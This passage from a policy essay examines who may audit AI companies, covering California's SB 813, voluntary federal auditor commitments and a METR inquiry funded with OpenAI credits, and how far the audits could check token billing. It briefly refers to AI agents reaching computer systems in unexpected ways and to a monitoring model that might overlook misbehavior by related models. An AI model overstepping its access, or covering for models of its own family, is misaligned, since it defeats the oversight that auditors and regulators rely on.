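California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. No company has to hire one. Under one earlier version, according to the history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), approved organizations would have certified models as safe, and a developer with a certified model would have had some protection in court. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

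The governor signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 doesn't mention inference compute, tokens or billing. It defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A token meter might count as such a control if false billing breaks California's consumer laws, but this is my reading and nobody seems to have tested it. The state will also select auditors for their skill in assessing risk, which differs from checking a meter.

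The second scheme is federal and voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditor's job is "to monitor model safety". The companies also promised internal controls to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The published commitments don't cover compute or bills. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set no date for finishing the audits.

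An auditor already working inside an AI company could later verify its compute use as well. An auditor checking whether a model reached systems it shouldn't have may need logs of what the model did, and complete logs would also show how many tokens it generated.

### When the audited company pays

A 2026 investigation shows how much an auditor can depend on the company under audit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack on Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and ran on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. At GPT-6 Astra's standard output price, $400,000 would buy 8 billion tokens.

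METR might not have been able to afford the inquiry without free credits from OpenAI, and OpenAI could have declined to give more. This doesn't prove that METR went easy on OpenAI, but it did make METR dependent on the company. METR also relied on the model to analyze the evidence, so if models in that family tended to overlook a certain kind of misbehavior, the analysis could have missed it too. An audit of token counts would have a further problem, because OpenAI's own meter would determine how fast the credits ran out.

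Under SB 813, an auditor may accept payment from the company it audits at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the findings. Even if the fee is fixed, an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The auditor must also report changes in its funding each year, and the state agency has to consider whether the auditor has any "operational or management dependence" on the company. If an organization like METR applied, the agency would have to decide whether running an inquiry on the company's own model counts as operational dependence.

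Money should be a smaller obstacle for an audit of compute, since checking 300 long traces should cost less than $150 by the estimate in the section on reruns. Even with the added cost of staff and secure hardware, an auditor could probably do this without funding from the provider. Access to the logs and weights is harder to obtain, and a provider can refuse or withdraw it. An auditor hired by the provider risks losing that access after an unwelcome finding.

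A regulator could fix this by choosing the auditor, collecting the fee from the provider and legally requiring the provider to grant access. The EU took a step in this direction in June 2026 by appointing 60 independent experts, whom Stan contrasts with the METR inquiry. But to verify a hidden trace, those experts would need the power to demand the logs as well as independence.

### The providers' case for secrecy

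Providers have good reasons not to publish everything an auditor would like to see. Raw traces could help competitors and attackers, as the first section explained, and every extra copy of the weights makes theft more likely. Logs contain customers' prompts, which may include medical questions or unreleased software.

These are strong arguments against publishing traces and weights, but an auditor can check a bill without publishing either. The auditor can work on the provider's premises, or use the proofs and attested meters described earlier, which can keep the trace and weights secret. To protect privacy, the auditor can send its own prompts or use records from customers who agree to take part. The provider mustn't be able to recognize those requests, or it could bill them more honestly than the rest.

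A rival could use a model's operations per token to estimate roughly how large the model is, and from that what it costs to run. The EU form handles a similar problem by giving different readers different levels of precision. The AI Office can request a model's exact number of parameters, while national authorities and companies that build on the model get a range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion. Regulators could treat inference energy the same way, with exact figures for themselves and ranges for customers.

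Individual trace lengths can also be sensitive, because the length of a response can hint at what a customer asked. Monthly totals for a large service reveal much less about customers. The main objection to publishing these totals is that they would show rivals how busy the service is. The US bill would let the EPA withhold trade secrets from its public website. Auditors designated under SB 813 may redact trade secrets from their reports if they explain why and keep the full version for five years.

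Secrecy also creates problems for people outside these arrangements. Fowler and colleagues couldn't estimate the energy use of any closed model directly, because the companies don't disclose their architectures. A confidential report to a regulator wouldn't have helped them, and it would help a customer with a disputed bill only if the regulator compared the report with the bill.
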